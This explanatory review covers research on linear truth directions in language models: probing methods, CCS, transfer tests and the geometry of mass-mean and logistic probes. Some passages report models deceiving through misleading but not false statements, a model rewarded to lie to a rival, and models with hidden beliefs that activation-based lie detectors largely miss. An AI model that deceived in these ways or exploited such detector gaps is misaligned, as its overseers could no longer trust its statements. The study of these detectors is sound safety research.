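# Evidence for a linear truth direction that generalizes across datasets in language models

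## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, a model computes many intermediate numbers, and several research groups report that they can tell from these numbers whether the text given to the model is true. They also report that one straight direction in the space of these numbers separates true statements from false ones, and that a direction found with statements about one subject also separates true from false statements about other subjects. Researchers call this a truth direction.

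In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", so that the next word had to be a verdict. The question is whether, once the model has processed the full stop and before it outputs a word, its activations already represent the sentence as false.

### From a sentence to a point in space

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The Chicago sentence has eight tokens if each word counts as one and the full stop as another. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads, which are small units working in parallel, move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a simple neural network processes each token's vector separately.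 Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so every token has a running total, called the residual stream, that all layers read from and write to. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so eight tokens produce just over a million numbers across all layers.

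Information in these models moves only forward through the text. The vector at "Chicago" cannot contain information from the later word "Canada", so the truth value of the sentence cannot appear before its last word. Most of the studies therefore read the activation at the end of the statement, usually at the full stop.

To read it they train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and returns a verdict, while the model itself stays unchanged. The probe never sees the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to looking at a brain scan of someone contemplating a claim and inferring, from the scan alone, whether the person believes it. The probes in this literature are mostly linear, and the version that Poulis and colleagues used is short enough to write out:

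p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results to get a score. The function σ converts that score to a value between 0 and 1, and a positive score means "probably true". Since w has as many entries as h, it is also an arrow in the same space, called the truth direction. Logistic regression adjusts w to minimize classification error, while a mass-mean probe uses the arrow from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

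Suppose a model represented each statement with two numbers instead of 4,096, placing two true statements at (1, 3) and (3, 5) and two false ones at (3, 1) and (5, 3). Neither coordinate alone separates the groups, because a value of 3 in either position belongs to one true and one false statement. But subtracting the first number from the second gives 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones. The truth direction is therefore (−1, 1), and a straight line perpendicular to it divides the two groups, which makes them linearly separable. If the true statements instead formed a ring around a cluster of false ones, no single direction would separate them, though a more flexible classifier could.

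Some studies report a probe's accuracy, which depends on where the cutoff between "true" and "false" falls. Others report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cutoff. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards, so the activations do separate the two groups along the probe's direction, but with the opposite sign. Poulis and colleagues found this in layers 4 to 10 of their model when they trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tested it on the same kind of statement with "not" inserted.

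### What "truth" means in these studies

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for the factual truth or falsehood of a declarative sentence, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They choose simple, uncontroversial sentences. Each sentence is text given to the model, which need not have written or endorsed it.

In question answering, correctness is a property of the reply. "What country is Paris in? France" contains a right answer but no declarative sentence, so on this definition it has no truth value. Other work probes whether a model's own outputs are correct, and those results may not carry over to statements given to the model.

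Honesty concerns whether a speaker's assertions match their beliefs, so an honest speaker can be mistaken. A dishonest speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

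Then there is compliance. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the reply is false and also exactly what the user requested. In most training data the true answer and the requested answer coincide, so a probe can learn either one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to pull them apart. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies has no way to distinguish "the bit is 1" from "the answer the task calls for is 1". Jayabahu applied such a probe to a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned, through rewards, to answer falsely in every test with a rival. Its AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first result looks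 like a model that has erased or hidden the truth, yet the bit was there to be read all along. (The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit outright, it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.)

Truth also differs from the probability that a language model assigns to a text, although true sentences are often probable. For affirmative statements about city locations, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely sentence is false.

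The other sense is the degree of belief that the model itself might have in a statement. A probe's output may not measure this, even though it looks like a degree of belief because it lies between 0 and 1. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using the example of a stock forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does very well by reversing every tip, so the forecasts rely entirely on the uncle's information but are the opposite of what he thinks. A probe is likewise trained for accuracy, and nothing in the training pushes its output to match the model's own view.

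### Why a truth label does not measure belief

The labels in these datasets record what the researchers know to be true. Where the model has learned something false, the label differs from what the model believes, and training pushes the probe toward the label. Researchers reduce this problem by using easy facts that the model has almost certainly learned. But these facts are also widely believed, easy to check online and printed in textbooks, so a direction for "commonly believed" would score as well on them as a direction for "true". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two using their statements.

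Herrmann and Levinstein require more than accuracy to call an internal representation a belief. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence does not change the verdict and negating it reverses the verdict. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works across all subjects, such as cities and numbers. The model should also use it in producing its output. These criteria are demanding, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and tested several lie detectors on them. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse than it had on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

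The claim about truth directions is more modest than a claim about belief, and most of it can stand without one.

### The argument in five premises

The claim is that language models have a general, linear representation of truth, which develops as they become more capable. This claim rests on five premises, and each needs a different kind of experiment to test it.

1. Truth can be decoded from activations. The test is to train a probe on labelled statements and try it on statements held back from training. The premise fails if the probe does no better than chance on facts the model handles well, or no better than a classifier that sees only the wording.

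2. A single linear direction suffices. Here researchers compare a linear probe with a more flexible one on the same activations. Failure means that the flexible probe succeeds and the linear one does not. The board game Othello supplies an example from outside the truth literature. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, probed a small model trained on Othello moves for whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.74 and a nonlinear one 0.89. With the squares relabelled as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the linear probe reached 0.99. So a linear failure can also mean that the researcher is asking for the wrong property.

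3. The direction is shared across datasets and is not a proxy for something else, such as likely wording. The experiment is transfer: train on one dataset and test on another with a different subject or sentence form, preferably one where the suspected proxy and the truth point opposite ways. A score near chance means that the probe learned something local to its training data. A score well below chance suggests a feature that goes with truth in one dataset and against it in the other. Failure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed on cases where a model had changed its answer to suit a user, yet one probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. A general direction existed, and the narrower training data had missed it.

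4. The model's output depends on the direction. Researchers train the model first and fit the probe afterwards, so a good probe score shows that the information is present and leaves open whether the model does anything with it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this disconnect among the main limitations of the method, and describes work in which probes recovered properties that were of no use for the task the model had learned. The remedy is to intervene. One can run the model on the Chicago sentence, shift its activations along the direction toward "true", and see whether the verdict moves from FALSE to TRUE. If the verdict stays put, or moves just as far under an arbitrary shift of the same size, the premise fails.

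5. The direction becomes more general in more capable models. Larger models get more facts right, so some rise in probe accuracy with size is no surprise. Better transfer does not follow from that. The experiment repeats the transfer tests on small and large members of one model family. The premise fails if accuracy rises within each dataset while the directions for different datasets stay as far apart as before.

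The premises are partly independent. A direction could transfer widely without influencing the output, or influence the output on only one subject. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, since almost everyone in this literature can get a probe to do well on the dataset it was trained on.

### Why accuracy on one dataset proves little

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit the labels of a few hundred training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorization on an older language model, ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it, a task that only memorization can solve. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored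 97.3% on naming parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Selectivity was therefore 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes whether or not truth directions exist. However, the control works best for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

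Testing on held-out statements detects memorization but not reliance on a proxy, because the held-out statements come from the same dataset and share its regularities. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow a standard example from image recognition, in which a classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand. It will then pass tests on similar photographs but label a cow on a beach as a camel. A dataset of statements without negations has the same flaw. A direction that tracks whether a subject and object go together will correctly separate "Chicago is in Canada" from "Toronto is in Canada" but misclassify "Chicago is not in Canada."

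Garg trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using any model's activations. Their accuracy was close to chance on most of the datasets, such as 0.46 on the statements about cities. But it reached 0.99 on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and 0.97 on "x is smaller than y". All the numbers in these sentences lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a sentence that opens with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost sure to be true, whatever follows. A probe's accuracy of 0.99 on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that the probe detects truth, because the number words alone are enough to reach that score.

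The comparison changes when the test uses a different dataset from the training. Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on both sets of number comparisons, dropped to 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 with the same training statements and test.

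## Classifiers that read truth from hidden states

A classifier that relies on the wording of its training statements should fail when the subject changes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) therefore tested their classifier on subjects left out of its training. They expected a model's activations to represent whether a statement is true because this helps predict the text that follows. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to correct the mistake, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

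### Five topics for training, a sixth for testing

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics. For five topics, they generated true statements from a table with one row per item, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from the row for hydrogen. To make a false statement, they took the value from another row at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"), and drew again if the two values matched. True and false statements therefore share their templates and most of their vocabulary. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and then the opposite of each, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

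They ran each statement through two 32-layer models, Meta's OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, and recorded the last token's activation at five layers. Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, and a final unit turns the last 64 values into a probability that the statement is true. The network has about 1.1 million weights, compared with about 4,096 for a linear probe on the same activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The table gives its accuracy on each held-out topic at the best layer for each model; guessing would score 50%.

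| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA-2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Accuracy fell toward the last layer, from 83% at layer 16 to 71% in LLaMA-2-7b and from 71% at layer 20 to 64% in OPT-6.7b. Picking the best of five layers after seeing the results inflates the figures slightly, but even LLaMA's worst layer was far above chance. Azaria and Mitchell suspect, but did not test, that accuracy differs between topics because the models' training data probably contains more about cities and companies than about elements and obscure animals.

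The most informative baseline was the same kind of classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, which averaged 54%. Those representations also carry the wording, so wording alone does not explain the 71% and 83%. When asked directly, with three or five labelled examples from the test topic in the prompt, OPT was also right 54% of the time. Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the truth labels and retrained the classifier, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random tags. It then fitted only 62.5% of its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so memorization explains only part of the fit.

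A harder test used sentences that OPT wrote itself. The researchers gave it a true statement, let it continue, and kept 245 continuations that made factual claims, which three people checked and labelled. A classifier trained on all six topics reached 64% accuracy at its best layer, which was layer 28 here. It called about 70% of the sentences true, although only 49% were. Its AUROC of 0.76 suggests that much of the error came from the cutoff. The researchers then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cutoff, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

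This is good evidence that the activations hold information about truth that is not tied to one topic. It does not identify a direction, because a network with hidden layers can separate true statements from false ones without a straight boundary. It also does not settle whether the shared information is truth, since Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers of this kind fail on negated statements.

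### More plausible falsehoods

Random swaps produce some absurd sentences, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a classifier could reject because they are strange. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first repeated the original experiment and got nearly identical results (82.8% for LLaMA-2-7b at layer 16, compared with 83.0% in the original). They then built false statements to which the model assigns high probability.

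They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For each true statement, they filled the template with every other value in the table and had the model score all the versions. They kept the fact only if the true version ranked among the most probable tenth, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They chose the false version from candidates whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true version's. In the resulting dataset, the false sentences were often more probable than the true ones.

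The original classifier, at layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b, averaged 74% on these statements, compared with 83% on the old versions of the same five topics. Retraining on the new statements raised the average to 77%. Accuracy stayed high on cities (89%, or 93% after retraining) but dropped on animals (58%, or 63% after retraining). Some of the original accuracy therefore probably came from implausible falsehoods, but the classifier kept most of its margin over chance when true statements were no longer more probable than false ones.

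Classifiers did much worse on the models' own answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept those that the model got right about half the time. Classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged below 60% at every layer of both models. The researchers took a mix of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has the knowledge but tends to hallucinate. It could equally mean that the model has no settled answer, which would leave little for a classifier to find. Still, the experiment shows that high scores on textbook statements are a poor guide to how well the method would catch a model's real mistakes.

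### Looking for a direction without labels

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on statements labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to find a linear direction without such labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

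1. Take a yes-no question and write it out with both answers, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the method never learns which.

2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token.

3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Without this step the most obvious difference within a pair would be the final word.

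4. Apply a linear probe to each version to get two numbers between 0 and 1, p(yes) and p(no), meant as the probabilities that each version is true.

5. Adjust the probe's weights to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first penalty, the consistency loss, pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second penalty, the confidence loss, discourages this. If the probe gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 for both, the total is 0.25, all from the confidence loss. To answer a new question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no) and says "yes" if the result exceeds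 0.5.

Which end of the direction means "true" remains open. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, so their evaluation uses one bit of information from the labels.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews and news topics as well as factual questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, excluding T0 because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. A direction trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about as good as training on each dataset separately. Adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. A prefix of correct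 answers had a similar effect, so the drop may reflect an unusual prompt rather than a misleading one.

The method's weakness is that properties other than truth can also satisfy its two penalties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions does so perfectly. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all other questions. Each pair of outputs would add up to 1 and contain a 0, so both penalties would be zero even though the outputs have nothing to do with truth.

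The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't establish that training a linear probe on real activations will produce one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with the word "Banana" added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial share of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

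This is a serious objection to CCS as a method for finding a model's knowledge, but it weakens the first premise much less. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations from the "Banana" experiment, the positive and negative reviews still formed separate groups, though less prominently than the two random words did. The activations therefore contained information about the reviews' sentiment, but CCS had found the more prominent distinction between the random words.

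*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why the search behaves this way by removing each loss in turn, using layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b. On statements about cities, CCS scored 99% with both losses, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, thus contributed little to its accuracy. The confidence loss rewards extreme outputs, which pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. In a clean dataset of true-false pairs, that is often the direction for truth. CCS fails when it is not, as on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 54%.

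Schouten and Bloem's own version uses the direction along which the two activations in a pair most nearly cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary along it. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead adds a clustering step to the normalization to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS, even with the best layer chosen for it, scores 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a newer method that also needs no labels scores 90.9%.

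### Does a nonlinear probe read more?

Labeled data lets researchers compare linear and nonlinear probes directly. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026), Aiersilan compared a linear probe with one that had two hidden layers, using three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model processed 400 items from each of four benchmarks, with answers or claims that the benchmark supplied.

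The best linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. The nonlinear probe's AUROC was within 0.010 of the linear probe's in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and within 0.005 in ten of them. A linear probe therefore captures nearly all of what separates true from false answers in these activations, at least for ranking. At a fixed cutoff, the nonlinear probe was sometimes more accurate. On the synthetic benchmark, its accuracy was 98% to 99%, compared with 91% to 96% for the linear probe.

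The high scores need careful interpretation because Aiersilan trained each probe on 70% of a benchmark and tested it on another 20% of the same benchmark. Aiersilan did not test transfer across datasets and names it as the next step. The perfect scores come from the synthetic benchmark, which has 400 items built from only 78 facts, so most facts very likely appear in both training and test. The experiment is strong evidence about the shape of the boundary within a dataset, but not about whether different datasets share it.

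Two other comparisons also found little advantage for nonlinear probes over linear ones. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) probed earlier or identical versions of these model families while they answered questions about a passage in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. The nonlinear probe rarely helped much, and with few examples of one class it sometimes did far worse, probably because it overfitted. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used Azaria and Mitchell's statements to probe Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe and a copy of the original three-layer network both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

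Haller and colleagues then altered the statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered versions. As the text became less like ordinary English prose, the original and new probes lost accuracy at nearly the same rate. The activations themselves separated true from false less well, since poor transfer cannot explain the decline in probes trained on altered text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the decline persisted even for questions that the model had answered correctly. How well truth can be decoded from activations therefore depends partly on how familiar the sentence looks.

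### When the probe and the model disagree

A probe sometimes labels a statement false when the model answers that it is true. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such cases in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and claims. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' answers in every comparison, by margins from under one percentage point to about 20. On CREAK, a collection of claims written by crowd workers, the probe for GPT-J scored 71.0% and the model's answers 50.4%.

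Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. If the model were hiding what it knew, there should be many cases in which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They found a significant number only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe gave a probability near 50%, or the probe and the model were each reliable on different questions. A weighted average of the two took advantage of that second pattern. For GPT-J on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it scored 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone.

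The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the model was given none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, it outperformed the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on the third dataset, BoolQ.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) found a simpler reason that a probe can outperform a model's answers, which is that the model can be biased toward one answer. The paper tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, could tell which of 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, while a linear probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964. Before outputting a word, the model scores every candidate word, and the gap between its scores for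 YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The gap always favored YES, but by varying amounts, so moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUROC advantage over the score gap was less than 0.01.

This does not explain Azaria and Mitchell's result for OPT, because they had noticed that OPT leaned toward "true" and set the cutoff at its average answer. Prompting still gave only 54% accuracy. The poor result seems to be due more to OPT than to prompting. When Haller and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B with six examples, its answers ranked the same statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, matching the probes.

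For recalling facts, adjusting the cutoff cannot close the whole gap between internal and output-based scores. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well the two kinds of score *rank* candidate answers, and shifting all the scores equally does not change a ranking. Across three models, the internal scores revealed more knowledge than any output-based score, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

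## Two ways to estimate a truth direction

The near-tie between linear and nonlinear probes supports the second premise, that one direction suffices, but it leaves open which direction. Since a probe often has far more weights than training statements, a great many directions separate the true statements from the false ones. These directions need not resemble each other. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained three kinds of linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted. At their best layers the probes were right between 81% and 97% of the time, yet their directions were close to perpendicular. (The average cosines ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they form a right angle.)

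### The formulas

The probes here differ only in how they choose the vector that scores an activation x. Logistic regression searches for the weights w that minimize

loss = −average of [y log σ(w · x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w · x))] + c|w|²

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The bracket is the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, the search never settles when some direction separates the training statements perfectly, because longer weights always lower the loss a little more. As the weights grow, they approach the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side. Those few statements then determine the result.

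A mass-mean probe needs no search. With μ⁺ as the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ as the mean of the false ones,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Marks and Tegmark also define a second version, which they use only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements:

p(true) = σ((Σ⁻¹θ) · x)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance. It measures how much each number in the activations varies, and how each pair varies together, after subtracting the true mean from each true activation and the false mean from each false one. Multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which statements with the same truth value differ widely and more weight to those along which they differ little.

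The vector Σ⁻¹θ is the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. It maximizes the ratio

J(w) = (w · θ)² / (w · Σw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the average scores of true and false statements, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. We can see why Σ⁻¹θ maximizes this ratio by whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the within-class spread is the same in every direction. No direction is then noisier than another, so the best one runs from one mean to the other. Scoring along that direction in the whitened space is the same as scoring along Σ⁻¹θ in the original one.

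Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this same direction, Σ⁻¹θ, if the true and false activations form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. If the clouds are also round, Σ⁻¹θ points the same way as θ, so the two methods give the same direction.

Real datasets are limited, and one of Marks and Tegmark's has 354 statements. If a model has 4,096 numbers per activation, an estimate of Σ from that dataset has no spread in thousands of directions, so it has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant λ to the spread in every direction and use (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ, where I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, the result points in almost the same direction as θ. The same is true of logistic regression on balanced data with a very heavy penalty c.

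### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two numbers, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The mean difference is θ = (2, 0), so the model encodes truth along the horizontal axis. A second feature, unrelated to truth, varies along f = (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 2, and a little noise with variance 0.1 affects every direction. Then

Σ = 4ffᵀ + 0.1I, with rows (1.54, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.66)

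Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.41) × the matrix with rows (2.66, −1.92) and (−1.92, 1.54)

Σ⁻¹θ = (5.32, −3.84)/0.41 ≈ (12.98, −9.37)

Only the direction matters, so we can use (1.30, −0.94). It is about 36 degrees from θ and 89 degrees from f, so the second feature barely affects projections onto it.

A true statement whose second feature is one standard deviation below average has activation (1, 0) − 2f = (−0.2, −1.6). Its score along θ is −0.4, so the plain mass-mean probe labels it false. Its score along the tilted vector is 1.30 × (−0.2) + (−0.94) × (−1.6) ≈ 1.24, so the tilted probe correctly labels it true. If the activations in each class are Gaussian, θ classifies 79% of statements correctly and the tilted vector 99.5%. The tilted vector is more accurate because it reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1.24 to 0.32, while reducing the gap between the two means only from 2 to 1.62.

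Changing a statement from false to true moves its activation horizontally, on average. The weight of −0.94 subtracts the second feature and doesn't mean that truth has a vertical component. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about the same confusion in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest case, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records the heartbeat alone. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of equal size even though the second contains no brain signal.

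The tilt helps only while the second feature stays the same. Suppose that in another dataset the unrelated variation runs along (0.6, −0.8). The accuracy of the tilted vector drops to 66%, while that of θ stays at 79%, which is the reason to use plain θ on new datasets. In practice the gap is smaller. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean and logistic probes transfer about equally well in larger models, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports small differences on medical questions in all but one writing style, where the mean difference did better.

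### When the mean difference misleads

The example assumed that the second feature was equally common among true and false statements. If it instead averages +1 among the true ones and −1 among the false ones, perhaps because the true sentences happen to be longer, the mean difference becomes (2, 0) + 2f = (3.2, 1.6). This is 27 degrees away from the truth axis because it now includes part of the second feature. The vector Σ⁻¹θ barely moves, from 36 to 34 degrees off the axis, because Σ still has high variance along f.

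That protection disappears if all true sentences have one length and all false sentences have another, shorter length. Length then doesn't vary within either class, so Σ doesn't capture it, and all the methods return the same mixture of truth and length. City statements without negations come close to this because they are true exactly when the city and the country go together, so no formula can separate truth from that association using those data alone.

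A mean-difference direction can look reliable even when it has absorbed another feature. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) estimated mean-difference directions for sentiment from separate halves of their data and checked whether the halves agreed. In one model's representations of Yoruba text, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.943, but the sentiment direction also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Agreement between halves is still useful, and in all 23 comparisons that Said and colleagues could make, mean-difference directions agreed better across halves than logistic regression weights did, so the mean difference is at least the steadier estimate.

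Researchers can prevent absorbed features through how they build the dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when each true item is paired with a false counterpart, the subtraction cancels whatever the two share. Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for their false city statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. For sentences that join two claims with "and", they made each claim true independently with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that half the combined sentences are true.

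### Boundary, encoding and behavior

"Truth direction" can thus mean either the vector that classifies best or the vector along which the model encodes truth. Haufe and colleagues call the first a filter and the second a pattern, and show that multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1.30, −0.94) is about (0.2, 0), which points the same way as θ. For Fisher's discriminant, the recovered pattern is always the mean difference, so it includes anything besides truth that contributes to that difference.

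A third candidate is the vector that changes the model's behavior most when researchers add it to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared it with the best classifier in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They increased λ in steps from small to large in (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ and tested each resulting vector both as a classifier and as an addition to the activations, on the truth of TruthfulQA answers and the sentiment of reviews. For a fair comparison, they scaled each added vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

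The best classifiers had λ close to the average within-class variance and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for θ. But the vectors that changed behavior most were much closer to θ. On TruthfulQA, the vector at or near the classification optimum shifted the model's preference for the true answer 21% to 64% as much as θ did. Marks and Tegmark also found that mass-mean directions were more effective than logistic ones in most of their interventions. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit paper, closely reproduces their mass-mean results for LLaMA-2-13B.

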